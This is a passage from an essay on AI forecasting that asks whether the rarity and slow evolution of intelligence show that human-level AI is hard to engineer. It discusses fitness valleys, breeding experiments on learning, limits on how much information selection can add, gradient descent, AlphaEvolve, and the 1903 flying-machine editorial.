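There is strong evidence that brains use a lot of energy, and reasonable evidence that their benefits depend on an animal's way of life. Together, these points explain much of why most animals have small brains. They explain less about apes and dolphins, which already support large brains but never developed human-level intelligence. For low benefits to explain these cases too, the benefits of still larger brains must have been too small to justify the extra energy.

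Culture is one possible reason. Without a store of knowledge to learn from, an ape with greater learning ability might soon run out of useful things to learn. But if large brains are a net benefit only once there is culture, and culture requires large brains, then the obstacle may have been getting started. Human-level intelligence could have been a net benefit to many species in which selection couldn't produce it step by step. Evidence about the drawbacks of large brains can't rule out such a fitness valley.

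To the extent that intelligence is rare because it seldom increases reproductive success, its rarity reflects how often natural selection favors it. Engineers can spend money on intelligence even where it wouldn't help an organism leave more offspring. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes a similar argument about the limits of the human brain, some of which may come from the need to save energy, shed heat and fit through the birth canal. Engineers can choose materials and methods that suit useful thinking without accepting the same compromises. Machines have their own limitations, and the essay concedes that brains still had strong advantages over supercomputers even in many fairly simple tasks. Engineers can study those limitations directly, however, rather than infer them from how few species are intelligent.

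This would greatly weaken the pessimistic inference. In the earlier example, someone begins with a 50% probability that human-level intelligence is hard to build. If almost no way of life rewards such intelligence, the chance of finding it rare is about 95% whether it is hard or easy to build. Learning that it is rare then leaves the probability at 50%.

This gives optimists only limited support. If selection seldom favoured human-level intelligence, its absence from other lineages does not show that it is hard to produce, but we also have few cases that show how readily selection produces it when it is favoured.

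## Is intelligence rare because it is hard for selection to produce?

Mayr also suggested that high intelligence may be rare because it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. In that case, many animals would leave more offspring if they were more intelligent, but selection seldom produces a workable series of changes that would make them so.

Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* contrasts the two explanations as they apply to learning. The nervous system may already be so complex and finely tuned that mutations hardly ever improve it. Alternatively, most species may have the genetic variation needed to evolve better learning, but benefit too little from it to outweigh its disadvantages. Breeding experiments can help decide between the two. Experimenters make better learning advantageous by letting only the best learners reproduce. If learning then improves quickly, a shortage of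 useful genetic variation did not hold it back.

### How selection can miss a useful trait

The simplest obstacle is a shortage of useful mutations. Another is that some traits need several parts that are useless on their own. Boyd and Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, describe models in which animals can pass on a behaviour only if one gene changes how the demonstrator acts and another changes how the observer responds. Neither gene helps without the other. If each is also slightly harmful alone, the population faces a fitness valley. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes this on a smaller scale. Its basic case is a pair of mutations that might affect two touching parts of a protein. Each is harmful alone, but together their effects cancel out.

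As a hypothetical example of how much a valley can slow evolution, suppose a population of one million organisms reproduces asexually, and mutations A and B each occur once in a million births. Either mutation alone reduces an organism's number of offspring by 1%, but both together increase it by 5%.

1. About one new carrier of A appears in each generation. Its line of descendants shrinks by 1% per generation, so it produces a total of about 100 carriers before it dies out. At any time there are therefore about 100 carriers of A and, for the same reason, about 100 carriers of B.
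2. These 200 carriers have about 200 offspring per generation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of gaining the missing mutation. An organism with both mutations appears about once every 5,000 generations.
3. Most new mutants leave no lasting descendants, even when the mutation is useful, because they start as single individuals and can easily die by accident. The chance that a useful mutation spreads is roughly twice its advantage, which is 10% here. The population therefore waits about 50,000 generations for a double mutant whose descendants take over.

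If A had instead raised the number of offspring by 1%, it would have had a 2% chance of spreading each time it appeared, and the wait would have been only about 50 generations. Wider valleys take far longer to cross. If the benefit required three mutations, and having only one or two of them reduced offspring by 1%, the wait would be about 170 million generations.

A population may also never cross a valley because a mutation with an immediate benefit spreads first. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models a population that can either acquire such a mutation or cross a valley to reach a larger benefit. With the numbers above, a single mutation with a 1% benefit would usually spread long before the pair with a 5% benefit, because selection doesn't delay the spread of a beneficial mutation when a better combination could arise later.

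Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, point out that sexual reproduction can bring together mutations from different individuals, but can also break up a useful combination. If A and B lie on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits A from a double mutant has only a 50% chance of also inheriting B from that parent, and nearly all possible mates carry neither. A 5% advantage cannot make up for losing half the combinations each generation. Valleys can therefore be harder to cross for animals such as apes than for microbes, unless the mutations lie close together or the population is so small that chance can spread a harmful mutation to all its members.

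Fitness valleys are easier to cross in larger populations. These produce more double mutants, so *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (2018) describes crossing as potentially likely in them. Crossing is also easier when there are more routes, as *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) notes. If a thousand different pairs of mutations would each give the same benefit as A and B, the wait in the example falls from 50,000 generations to 50.

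A valley may also disappear for a time when the environment changes. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) considers populations in changing conditions but, to keep the mathematics manageable, assumes that the intermediate forms do badly in all of them. In nature, a form that does badly in a forest might do well after the forest dries out. An ability to learn may also let a population cross a valley, according to theoretical work by Borenstein and colleagues that Kawecki cites. This suggests that some intelligence could make it easier to evolve more.

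These calculations show that a useful trait can remain absent for a very long time, but they don't show that human-level intelligence is such a trait. To show that, we would need to know how many mutations it required, how harmful the intermediate stages were and how many other routes could have led to it, and nobody knows any of these things.

### Breeding fruit flies to learn

We can learn about smaller improvements from experiments. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept eight populations of flies in conditions that rewarded learning, and eight more for comparison. In every generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on orange-flavoured or pineapple-flavoured jelly. For the first three hours, one flavour offered to the experimental flies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Mery and Kawecki then replaced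 both jellies with quinine-free ones. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid three to six hours later on the flavour that had not been bitter. The bitter flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit would not have helped for long.

At first, the flies showed no sign of remembering which flavour had been bitter. From about generation 15, the experimental populations clearly avoided it (Mery, 2003, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*). Without quinine, they chose between the flavours much as the comparison flies did, so their inborn tastes had not changed. They also used what they had learned when Mery and Kawecki tested them with apple and tomato. The comparison flies could also learn, but they needed more training and forgot sooner.

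Kawecki reports that the experimental flies were also better at learning that a certain smell preceded violent shaking, a task with a different signal, punishment and response. Selection had apparently improved their ability to learn from unpleasant experiences, not just their memory for fruit.

Selection for learning also made the flies' larvae worse competitors. For *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki raised larvae alongside a white-eyed strain with too little food for all of them. Flies from the comparison populations made up about 80% of the survivors when competing against this strain, while flies from the populations bred for learning made up only about 55%. This disadvantage appeared before the flies were old enough to lay eggs on any fruit.

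The trade-off also works in reverse. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes flies that became worse learners as they adapted to poor food. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, and that flies bred for learning had shorter lives. Kawecki doubts that the effect on lifespan matters much in nature, where few flies reach old age. Competition between larvae for food probably matters far more.

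Learning ability can also decline when it becomes less useful. The New York Times (2014) reports that Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so they no longer had to compete for mates. After a few dozen generations, the flies were worse at learning.

Other insects have responded to selection about as quickly, but not always with a similar drawback. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* reports that parasitic wasps bred to associate a colour with a place to lay eggs improved significantly within 10 generations. *What are the costs of learning?* found no differences between these wasps and ordinary ones in lifespan, fat content, body size or number of eggs. But their learning ability declined once selection stopped, which suggests a small drawback that those measurements did not detect. Kawecki also mentions a failed attempt, in which selecting flies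 for avoiding a smell they had learned to associate with shaking did not make later generations better at avoiding it.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Larger brains also evolved quickly when experimenters selected for them. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) discuss their experiment on guppies, a small tropical fish, in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. They started from wild-caught stock and bred three lines with large brains for their body size and three with small ones. In each generation, they chose which families would continue the line by the parents' brain weight, corrected for body size.

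*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* gives the difference as 13.6% in the fourth generation and about 12.5% in the fifth. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a higher fifth-generation difference, 15.4%, and an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. The gap grew by about 4.5 percentage points per generation over the first two generations and by an average of about 3 over all five. These figures compare lines bred in opposite directions, so neither line moved that far from the original fish.

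Large-brained female guppies did better than small-brained females in a task that required distinguishing quantities. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The smaller guts fit the trade-off that Aiello and Wheeler proposed for humans. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello cautions against extending the result beyond guppies and hopes for similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

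The learning result is less secure than the change in brain size. Healy and Rowe disputed that it showed larger brains to be better at learning, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended their interpretation. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) added support in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, finding that large-brained males learned a maze faster. But brain size did not predict how females learned in a later test in which the rewarded choice repeatedly switched. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* suggests that even the survival benefit depends on the fish's sex.

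### What a fast response can show

Mery and Kawecki's flies improved at learning within a few dozen generations once the experimenters changed which flies left offspring, and the guppies responded even faster. If useful inherited differences in learning hardly ever occurred in flies, the experimenters would have had little to select. For improvements of this size, the evidence therefore favours the explanation that the benefit is usually too small for selection to favour them.

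The drawbacks of better learning strengthen this conclusion because they suggest why wild populations had not already evolved the same improvement. Without drawbacks, it would be puzzling that wild flies lacked an ability that was easy to evolve. The drawbacks need not be large, however. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists an absence of selection for better learning as another possible reason why most animals learn only moderately well. The wasps may have had little use for learning faster.

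However, a trait's drawbacks can depend on how hard the trait is to design. Kawecki attributes the fly larvae's poor competitiveness to side effects of the same gene variants that improved learning. Other mutations might improve learning without harming the larvae, but be so rare that they never appeared in the experiment. In that case, better learning would have little net benefit only because the harmless ways to produce it were too rare for selection to act on. The experiment shows that flies can be bred to learn better and that this harmed their larvae, but not that the harm was unavoidable.

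None of these experiments can show how hard it is to make much larger changes. The guppies changed rapidly because selection drew on standing genetic variation, the differences already present in the population. Selection can combine these differences quickly, but once it has used them up, further change has to wait for new mutations. Extrapolating from the early rate could therefore be misleading. At 1.5% per generation, a large-brained line would triple its relative brain size in about 75 generations, or a few decades, but only if useful variation never ran out and a much larger brain still worked, developed normally and fit inside a guppy.

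The gap in ability is even wider. According to Kawecki, a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a human has about 100 billion, a million times as many. Flies that remember a bitter taste for longer are not measurably closer to language. Any fitness valleys that matter for human-level intelligence could lie far beyond anything a laboratory population will reach.

### A capacity that pays only when others have it

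*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) proposes an obstacle at one of these later stages. Many animals have culture in the sense that they learn habits from one another. Young rats, for example, come to prefer foods they smell on other rats' fur. But most animal traditions consist of things that individuals could have learned alone. Human culture is cumulative, and includes tools and knowledge that nobody could have invented in one lifetime.

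Boyd and Richerson think that cumulative culture requires observational learning, the ability to acquire a new behaviour by watching someone else do it. Their example is an early human relative who learns to strike useful flakes from a stone. Companions who spend time at the same place might discover the technique for themselves. But if one of them then finds a better way to make flakes, the improvement is lost when its inventor dies unless others can copy it.

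If observational learning is so valuable, why did it not evolve more often? Intelligence and social life do not seem to be enough to produce it. Capuchin monkeys are clever, use tools and live in groups, but Boyd and Richerson cite laboratory evidence that these monkeys do not learn by observation. Boyd and Richerson therefore treat observational learning as a separate capacity with its own drawback, and ask when selection would favour it.

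In their simpler model, each animal can learn a useful skill alone or, if it has the capacity, copy the skill from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Let *p* be the chance of learning the skill alone, *c* the chance per generation that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless, *B* the benefit of copying the skill instead of trying to learn it alone, and *K* the cost of the capacity to copy. When copiers are rare, the capacity spreads only if:

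*p*(1 − *c*)*B* > *K*

Once copiers are common, it persists if:

*p*(1 − *c*)*B* / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*] > *K*

Suppose that *p* and *c* are both 0.01 and that *B* is 0.2, so copying the skill raises fitness by 20% of the normal level. A rare copier gains only about 0.2% on average, because 99% of the animals it might watch don't have the skill. In a population of copiers, those who acquire the skill pass it on, and about half the population has it at any time. The average gain is then about 10%. A capacity for copying that lowers fitness by 1% therefore could not spread while rare, even though the average gain would be about ten times that loss if every animal already had the capacity.

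The exact result depends on how many others an animal can watch. With the same numbers but ten animals to observe instead of one, a rare copier would gain about 1.9%, enough to offset the disadvantage of being able to copy. Watching more animals helps only with skills that some individuals discover unaided, because otherwise there is nobody skilled to copy. Boyd and Richerson's other model covers skills that nobody can invent alone by letting small improvements accumulate over generations. In that model, a rare imitator can gain only about as much as one generation of individual learning provides, while a member of an imitating population benefits from many generations of it.

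Both models also assume that animals copy random members of the previous generation. If the young mostly copied their own parents, a family of copiers could build up skills while copiers were still rare elsewhere, and the obstacle would be smaller.

Boyd and Richerson call the obstacle an "adaptive valley". They suggest that our ancestors crossed it by accident, when an ability that had evolved for another purpose also made imitation possible. They propose that this ability may have been a theory of mind, the understanding that others have their own beliefs and goals. It might first have helped animals predict their companions' behavior, and only later helped them see why a companion's action was worth copying. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) calls the same obstacle the "not-favored-when-rare barrier" and proposes that it explains why many animals became better learners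 during the ice ages but only humans developed complex traditions.

This barrier fits both explanations of rarity. The capacity to copy fails to spread because at first it does more harm than good, as the low-payoff explanation requires. Animals would do much better if they all had it, but the initial disadvantage is a valley that selection cannot cross by small, immediately useful steps, which is the central claim of the design-difficulty explanation.

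The imitator's problem is like the two-mutation valley, except that better mutations would not solve it. An organism with both A and B benefits at once, even if it is the only one of its kind, but a perfectly formed imitator gains almost nothing until there are others worth imitating. An engineer could solve this problem by giving a machine access to knowledge that people have already accumulated.

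### Comparing the predictions

The table considers each explanation on its own, but both could contribute, and the explanation could differ between stages of intelligence.

| Evidence | If intelligence seldom pays | If selection seldom finds a way to it | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to breeding | Fast, usually with a cost to other traits | Slow or absent | Fast for small improvements in flies, wasps and guppies; clear costs in flies and guppies, slight ones in wasps |
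| Brain reduction | Common where a large brain becomes less worthwhile | Rare, because more intelligence would usually help | Smaller brains in mountain populations of two groups of rodents |
| Repeated origins | Several, in ways of life that reward intelligence | Few, even where intelligence would help | Several for complex animal cognition; one for human-level intelligence |
| Speed once conditions are right | Fairly fast | Long and unpredictable delays | Unknown for human-level intelligence, because nobody knows when conditions became right |

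Most of the findings in the table support the view that intelligence is rare because it usually brings little advantage, but they concern small improvements or the abilities of animals such as octopuses and crows, not language and cumulative technology.

The speed of human evolution would be more informative if we knew when greater intelligence first became advantageous for our ancestors. The human brain grew quickly by evolutionary standards, but that growth could have started soon after intelligence became more advantageous, or only after a long wait for the mutation that made it possible. Fossils show when brains grew, but they don't show when a larger brain would first have been an advantage.

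It is also unclear why apes and dolphins did not evolve greater intelligence. They may have had little to gain from it, lacked a particular set of mutations, or faced a barrier like the one in Boyd and Richerson's models. We would see only one case of human-level intelligence under any of these explanations. The worst obstacle for engineers would be if intelligence required many parts that work only in one precise combination, which could hinder them a great deal unless they understood how the parts fit together.

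## How good a designer is natural selection?

If natural selection were as good a designer as a skilled team of engineers, anything hard for selection would probably be hard for people too. If it is a much poorer designer, its failures are weaker evidence that something is hard to engineer, and its successes are stronger evidence that people could engineer the same thing. Selection is blind and slow, but it had billions of years and a whole planet, so its quality as a designer depends on how much such a search can achieve on that scale.

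### How selection searches

Each round of selection starts with new variation from mutation and, in sexual species, from the mixing of the parents' genes. Mutations occur without regard to what would help the organism. Some organisms then leave more offspring than others, partly because of inherited differences and partly through luck. The number of offspring depends on everything about the organism at once. A bird that fails to breed may have had poor eyesight, a parasite or bad luck, and the next generation inherits no record of the cause. Engineers, by contrast, can take apart a failed prototype to find the fault.

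Engineers can also learn from past failures. Someone who has seen ten versions of a part crack in the same place has good reason not to build another like them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution, by contrast, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

Chance wastes many of the improvements that do occur. Suppose a mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 1,000. A standard formula gives the chance that its descendants eventually take over:

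| Effect on number of offspring | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| 0.01% fewer | 0.09% |
| None | 0.10% |
| 0.01% more | 0.11% |
| 0.1% more | 0.23% |
| 1% more | 2.0% |

A slightly useful mutation is hardly more likely to spread than a slightly harmful one. Selection starts to make a clear difference when the advantage reaches roughly one divided by the population size, which is 0.1% in a population of 1,000.

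The effective population size determines how small a reproductive advantage can be before chance outweighs selection. It is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use a figure of 10,000 in an example based on the human genome. If a mutation in a population of that size improved learning but raised reproduction by much less than 0.01%, its spread would depend almost entirely on luck. Engineers can keep an improvement that small if they can measure it.

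### How much information selection can add

Biologists have tried to measure selection's speed by treating it as a process that stores information in genomes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. DNA has four letters, so selection adds two bits when it fixes a particular letter at a position that could otherwise have held any of them. A position where every letter works equally well carries no information in this sense.

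*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names the geneticist Motoo Kimura as one of the first to look at selection this way. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura measured the information in a genome by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. He found that information accumulates in proportion to the "substitutional load", the loss of fitness involved in replacing one gene variant with a better one.

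In a simple case, suppose the better variant starts in one organism out of 1,000.

1. By chance alone, it would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. Making that outcome certain adds log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.
2. The old variant disappears because its carriers leave fewer offspring. Added up over all the generations this takes, the load is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9.
3. Each unit of load therefore adds about 1.44 bits, whatever the starting frequency.

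Kimura used a load of 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that adds up to about 140 million bits over the 500 million years he allowed since the start of the Cambrian period, when many animal groups first appear in the fossil record. His own estimate was on the order of 100 million bits. He derived the load from a theoretical principle rather than from measurements, so the reliability of the total depends on that principle.

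Robert Worden reached an even lower figure in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). He considered only information that affects an organism's traits, and argued that the strength of selection on a trait limits how fast information about it can increase. The limit is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. A summary on LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive. Picking one child in eight takes three yes-or-no choices, so selection could add at most three bits. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this idea to argue about how much information the human genome could hold, but computer simulations did not support his argument.

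The physicist David MacKay found that sex could make selection much faster. In his model, a population that relies on mutation alone gains up to about one bit of information per generation, while one that also shuffles its genes through sex can gain an amount that grows with the square root of its genome size.

Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a good or a bad variant, and half the variants in the population are good. The average organism has 5,000 good variants, but sex shuffles the variants, so the number varies between organisms with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population breeds, those parents average about 5,040, and so will their offspring. Shuffling then restores most of the spread, and selection can act again. With four times as many sites, the gain per generation would double. Without sex, the population soon consists of near copies of its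 best members, and further improvement depends on new mutations.

MacKay's result depends on his assumption that each good variant adds the same amount to fitness, whatever the other genes are. Worden thinks this is so unrealistic that the result has no bearing on real organisms. Genes do often affect one another, as the paired mutations in a fitness valley do. But the Alignment Forum's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* notes that if MacKay is right, Worden's calculation of his own limit must be wrong or need an additional assumption.

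Hledík and colleagues identify such an assumption. Kimura and Worden worked with deterministic models, which leave out chance. Hledík and colleagues include it, and define information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes. They prove a more general limit:

Information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much fitness varies among its members. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects the choice of both parents. Their example has *N* = 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03, a modest amount of variation:

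2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

Over a million generations, this would add up to 600 million bits, a tenth of the most that the human genome could conceivably hold. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that selection added that much. Some of the selection was probably strong, and strong selection is less efficient. Changing conditions may also have reversed earlier gains.

Strong selection is less efficient because much of its effect is to make a variant spread faster. In the extreme case, one organism in a population of 10,000 carries a useful variant and only that organism reproduces. The variant takes over in a single generation, which adds about 13 bits but takes 13 units of *C*, or one bit per unit. Very weak selection only slightly raises a variant's chance of taking over, but in a population of the same size it can add as many as 10,000 bits per unit.

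This also makes the loss of weakly useful mutations less serious. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, each with an effect so small that chance largely determined which variant was common. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits of information per site, but 88 bits in total, enough to keep the trait that all the sites influenced far from the value expected by chance. If intelligence depends on many genes with small effects, selection could improve it without much control over any one gene.

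The estimates therefore run from a fraction of a bit to hundreds of bits per generation. They differ partly because they use different definitions of information, and the highest is an upper limit that real populations may never approach. None of them measures how useful the information is, since a bit that affects the colour of a feather counts as much as one that improves memory. Selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations to preserve what it has already added, whereas engineers can store a finished program and copy it without error.

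### The comparison with gradient descent

Developers train most current AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The training program runs the network on some examples and measures the network's error. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. It changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and starts again with new examples.

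Calculating which way to adjust every weight in a network takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Finding the same directions by trial and error would require at least one extra run for each weight, or a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. This is only a loose comparison between gradient descent and natural selection, and it doesn't show that gradient descent is about a billion times as efficient.

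A sexual population tests many inherited differences at once. When many genes each have a small effect on a trait, the trait's average value changes by roughly its inherited variation multiplied by its effect on fitness. The population therefore also moves in a direction that raises fitness, though chance disturbs the movement and it can use only the variation that is present. Calculating a direction for each of a billion weights doesn't provide a billion bits of useful information, because the directions all come from the same few examples and the next examples may reverse many of them.

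Selection and gradient descent also act on different things. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the idea that evolution programmed the brain. He points out that genes do not specify the strengths of the connections between neurons, which are the closest equivalent of a network's weights. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the body develops. A mutation might make the whole brain larger or change how it folds, but it would not usually add a connection between two particular neurons.

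Brette also objects to the word "programming", which means writing instructions to achieve a goal. Natural selection has no goal, so he regards the claim that evolution programs brains as intelligent design rather than Darwinism. He does not think learning is programming either, because learning changes the brain through particular biological processes, and a cat cannot rearrange its connections to play chess.

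Brette is right that selection did not aim at intelligence, and anyone who treats the history of life as one long attempt to produce it will misjudge how hard it was for selection to produce. But the optimistic argument needs only the premise that a process without a goal produced intelligent animals, which Brette accepts. His point about genes is a stronger objection to the comparison with gradient descent. Selection changed the rules by which brains develop and learn, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure and learning method people have already chosen. A fair comparison would also have to include the researchers' own search for good structures and training methods, much of which is trial and error.

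Gradient descent has no foresight either. It follows the slope at the current position, and a direction that reduces the error now may lead to a worse network in the end. Foresight comes from the people who decide what to train and when to start again.

### Constraints that engineers escape

Natural selection also had to solve problems that have little to do with thinking:

- **Growth.** An animal's brain has to assemble itself from a single fertilised cell while the rest of the body grows around it. A factory can make components separately and connect them when they are finished.
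- **Repair.** A body has to heal its injuries and replace worn-out molecules while it keeps running. Technicians can switch off a computer and fit a new part.
- **Fuel.** An animal runs on food, and needs chemical machinery to turn food into energy its cells can use. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the evolution of such molecules may have taken up a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. Engineers can use the electricity supply.
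- **Continuous survival.** An unfinished machine, unlike an intermediate form in evolution, does not have to survive.

Natural selection must also work within the limits of living tissue. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes neurons in the human cortex as close to the smallest workable size. In smaller neurons, the channels that carry electrical signals would open at random often enough to make the cells misfire. Signals between neurons also travel slowly, which makes it harder for a very large brain to respond in time. Electronic circuits have problems with noise and delay too, but at different sizes and speeds.

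Much of selection acted on traits other than intelligence. Parasites evolve ways past their hosts' immune systems, the hosts evolve new defences, and neither may end up better off. Among social animals, according to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, being likeable enough to benefit from others' intelligence may sometimes improve fitness more than being intelligent does. If only a hundredth of the variation in fitness in the earlier example came from differences in intelligence, the limit of 600 bits per generation would leave roughly six bits for intelligence.

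Weak selection for intelligence also delays later changes because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, a change that depends on an earlier one has to wait for it to spread. They also think engineers could notice when a search is stuck and make it try more unusual designs and refine existing ones less.

Shulman and Bostrom are very uncertain how much computation a search could save by avoiding these inefficiencies. For all they know, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The largest of these savings is a hundred billion billion times the smallest, so we cannot tell from a list of selection's faults, however long, whether such a search is practical.

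### What selection had in its favour

Natural selection could work despite being wasteful because it ran so many trials at once. Eric Baum, a computer scientist whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, estimated very roughly that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. The lower figure is too small if it includes bacteria and similar microbes, since Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 4–6 × 10<sup>30</sup> of these are alive today.

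Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have worked by brute force. Even if each of 10<sup>40</sup> creatures had tested a different sequence of DNA, they could not have covered every possible sequence of 67 letters, and the human genome has about three billion. Selection must therefore have worked by building on partial successes. This supports the optimists' view that some path of workable designs led to human intelligence, but it is not evidence that the path was easy to find.

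Only a small fraction of those creatures had brains. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects alive at any time at about 10<sup>19</sup>. If that many had bred once a year for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, the total would be 10<sup>28</sup> insects. To match that with a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) tests, engineers would need each test to achieve as much as 10<sup>16</sup> insect lives. An efficiency gain of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude would be far too small, while 25 would be more than enough. The requirement may be much lower because most insects were not under strong selection for intelligence, but nobody knows by how much.

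Natural selection also tested animals in the real world, where nobody had to simulate their food, weather, rivals and predators. Simulating such a world on a computer would take a lot of computing power, and a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers need anything close to this. They think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, where fast instincts and sharp eyesight may matter more. That seems likely for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is less clear for abilities such as judging people's intentions, because the designer of the test has to know in advance what a good answer looks like. In nature nobody has to know this, since animals that misjudge a rival tend to leave fewer offspring.

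Selection may even have improved how it searches. Baum argues that the organisation of the genome is valuable for evolution because it affects what kinds of change a mutation can produce. Brette's example of a mutation that enlarges the brain fits this idea, because the mutation need not specify each new neuron. The existing process of development can supply the neurons and connect them to the rest of the brain. A random change to a computer program is much more likely to stop it working.

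Engineers still cannot match some of natural selection's results. No machine can grow from a single cell, repair itself and copy itself from materials it finds around it, as even simple animals do. These abilities came from the same constraints that made selection's task harder. Natural selection is therefore a poor designer judged by how much it achieves per trial, but a very good one judged by its best results. The first judgement matters more for how quickly engineers could repeat its work, but the second is a reason not to assume that they could equal everything it made.

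### Search with better guesses

Engineers can replace the random mutations of an evolutionary algorithm with informed guesses. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does this to evolve computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

A user supplies an initial program and a way to score it automatically. AlphaEvolve then shows earlier programs and their scores to language models, which propose changes to the code. It runs and scores the new versions, and stores promising ones in a database to use in the next round. The language models have learned from a great deal of human writing and code, so unlike natural selection, they can propose a change because it worked in a similar program, or combine ideas from different fields.

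AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, based on an algorithm from 1969, used 49. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

Novikov and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered. On two mathematical problems, the results were worse when the language models had to start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes, and when the system used only a small language model. Selection and informed guessing therefore both contributed.

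AlphaEvolve shows that a directed search can find good designs in far fewer trials than blind mutation would probably need. It is much weaker evidence that such a search could have produced intelligence from nothing. The system works on problems with an automatic score, and its guesses come from models already trained on the products of human intelligence. This gives today's engineers a large advantage that natural selection never had, so the system's success cannot show how hard the original search was.

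## What do flight and other technologies show?

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River about a hundred yards from its launching ramp. Two days later, the New York Times ridiculed him in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer guessed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. On that basis, he thought mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew one 69 days after the editorial appeared.

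### The mistake in the editorial

The writer's guesses about how long birds took to evolve flight were far too low, since wings took millions of years to evolve. But more accurate figures would have made the forecast worse. If bird flight took ten million years to evolve and engineers needed a thousand times as long, as the writer assumed, a flying machine would take ten billion years. The mistake was to assume that engineering time grows in proportion to evolutionary time.

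The writer had two reasons for expecting engineers to be slower. The first was that living matter helps to improve itself, since a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can, while a machine passively obeys natural laws. Natural selection does not work this way, because a bird may get stronger by practising but its chicks do not inherit the extra strength. The second reason was that builders can never make a machine that exactly matches their calculations, and in flight even small errors may be fatal. That was a real difficulty, but engineers can correct their errors in the next machine.

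The editorial was partly a joke, and one bad forecast doesn't discredit every comparison with evolution. Someone who had made the same argument in 1503 would have been right that no flying machine was coming soon. But the time birds took to evolve was the same whether someone considered it in 1503 or 1903, so nobody could have used it to work out which year was close to success. Success was close in 1903 because engines, materials and knowledge of how air behaves had improved.

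### Why a complex brain is weak evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) used flight to criticise a common kind of argument that powerful AI is far away. Someone who argues this way picks a property of the human brain, such as its ability to learn from few examples. They say that the property seems important, that evolution took a long time to produce it, and that nobody knows how to build it, and they conclude that powerful AI must be a long way off.

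Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replies that we should expect to find such properties even if AI were easy to build. Suppose that a simple artificial neural network could match a person if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Evolution would still have given us small, complicated and efficient brains, for several reasons:

- The energy needs and slow childhood that come with a large brain would be far worse, so a smaller brain with more inborn instincts would often do better.
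- Selection already tests enormous numbers of individuals, so it can find many small improvements in the brain's design at no extra cost.
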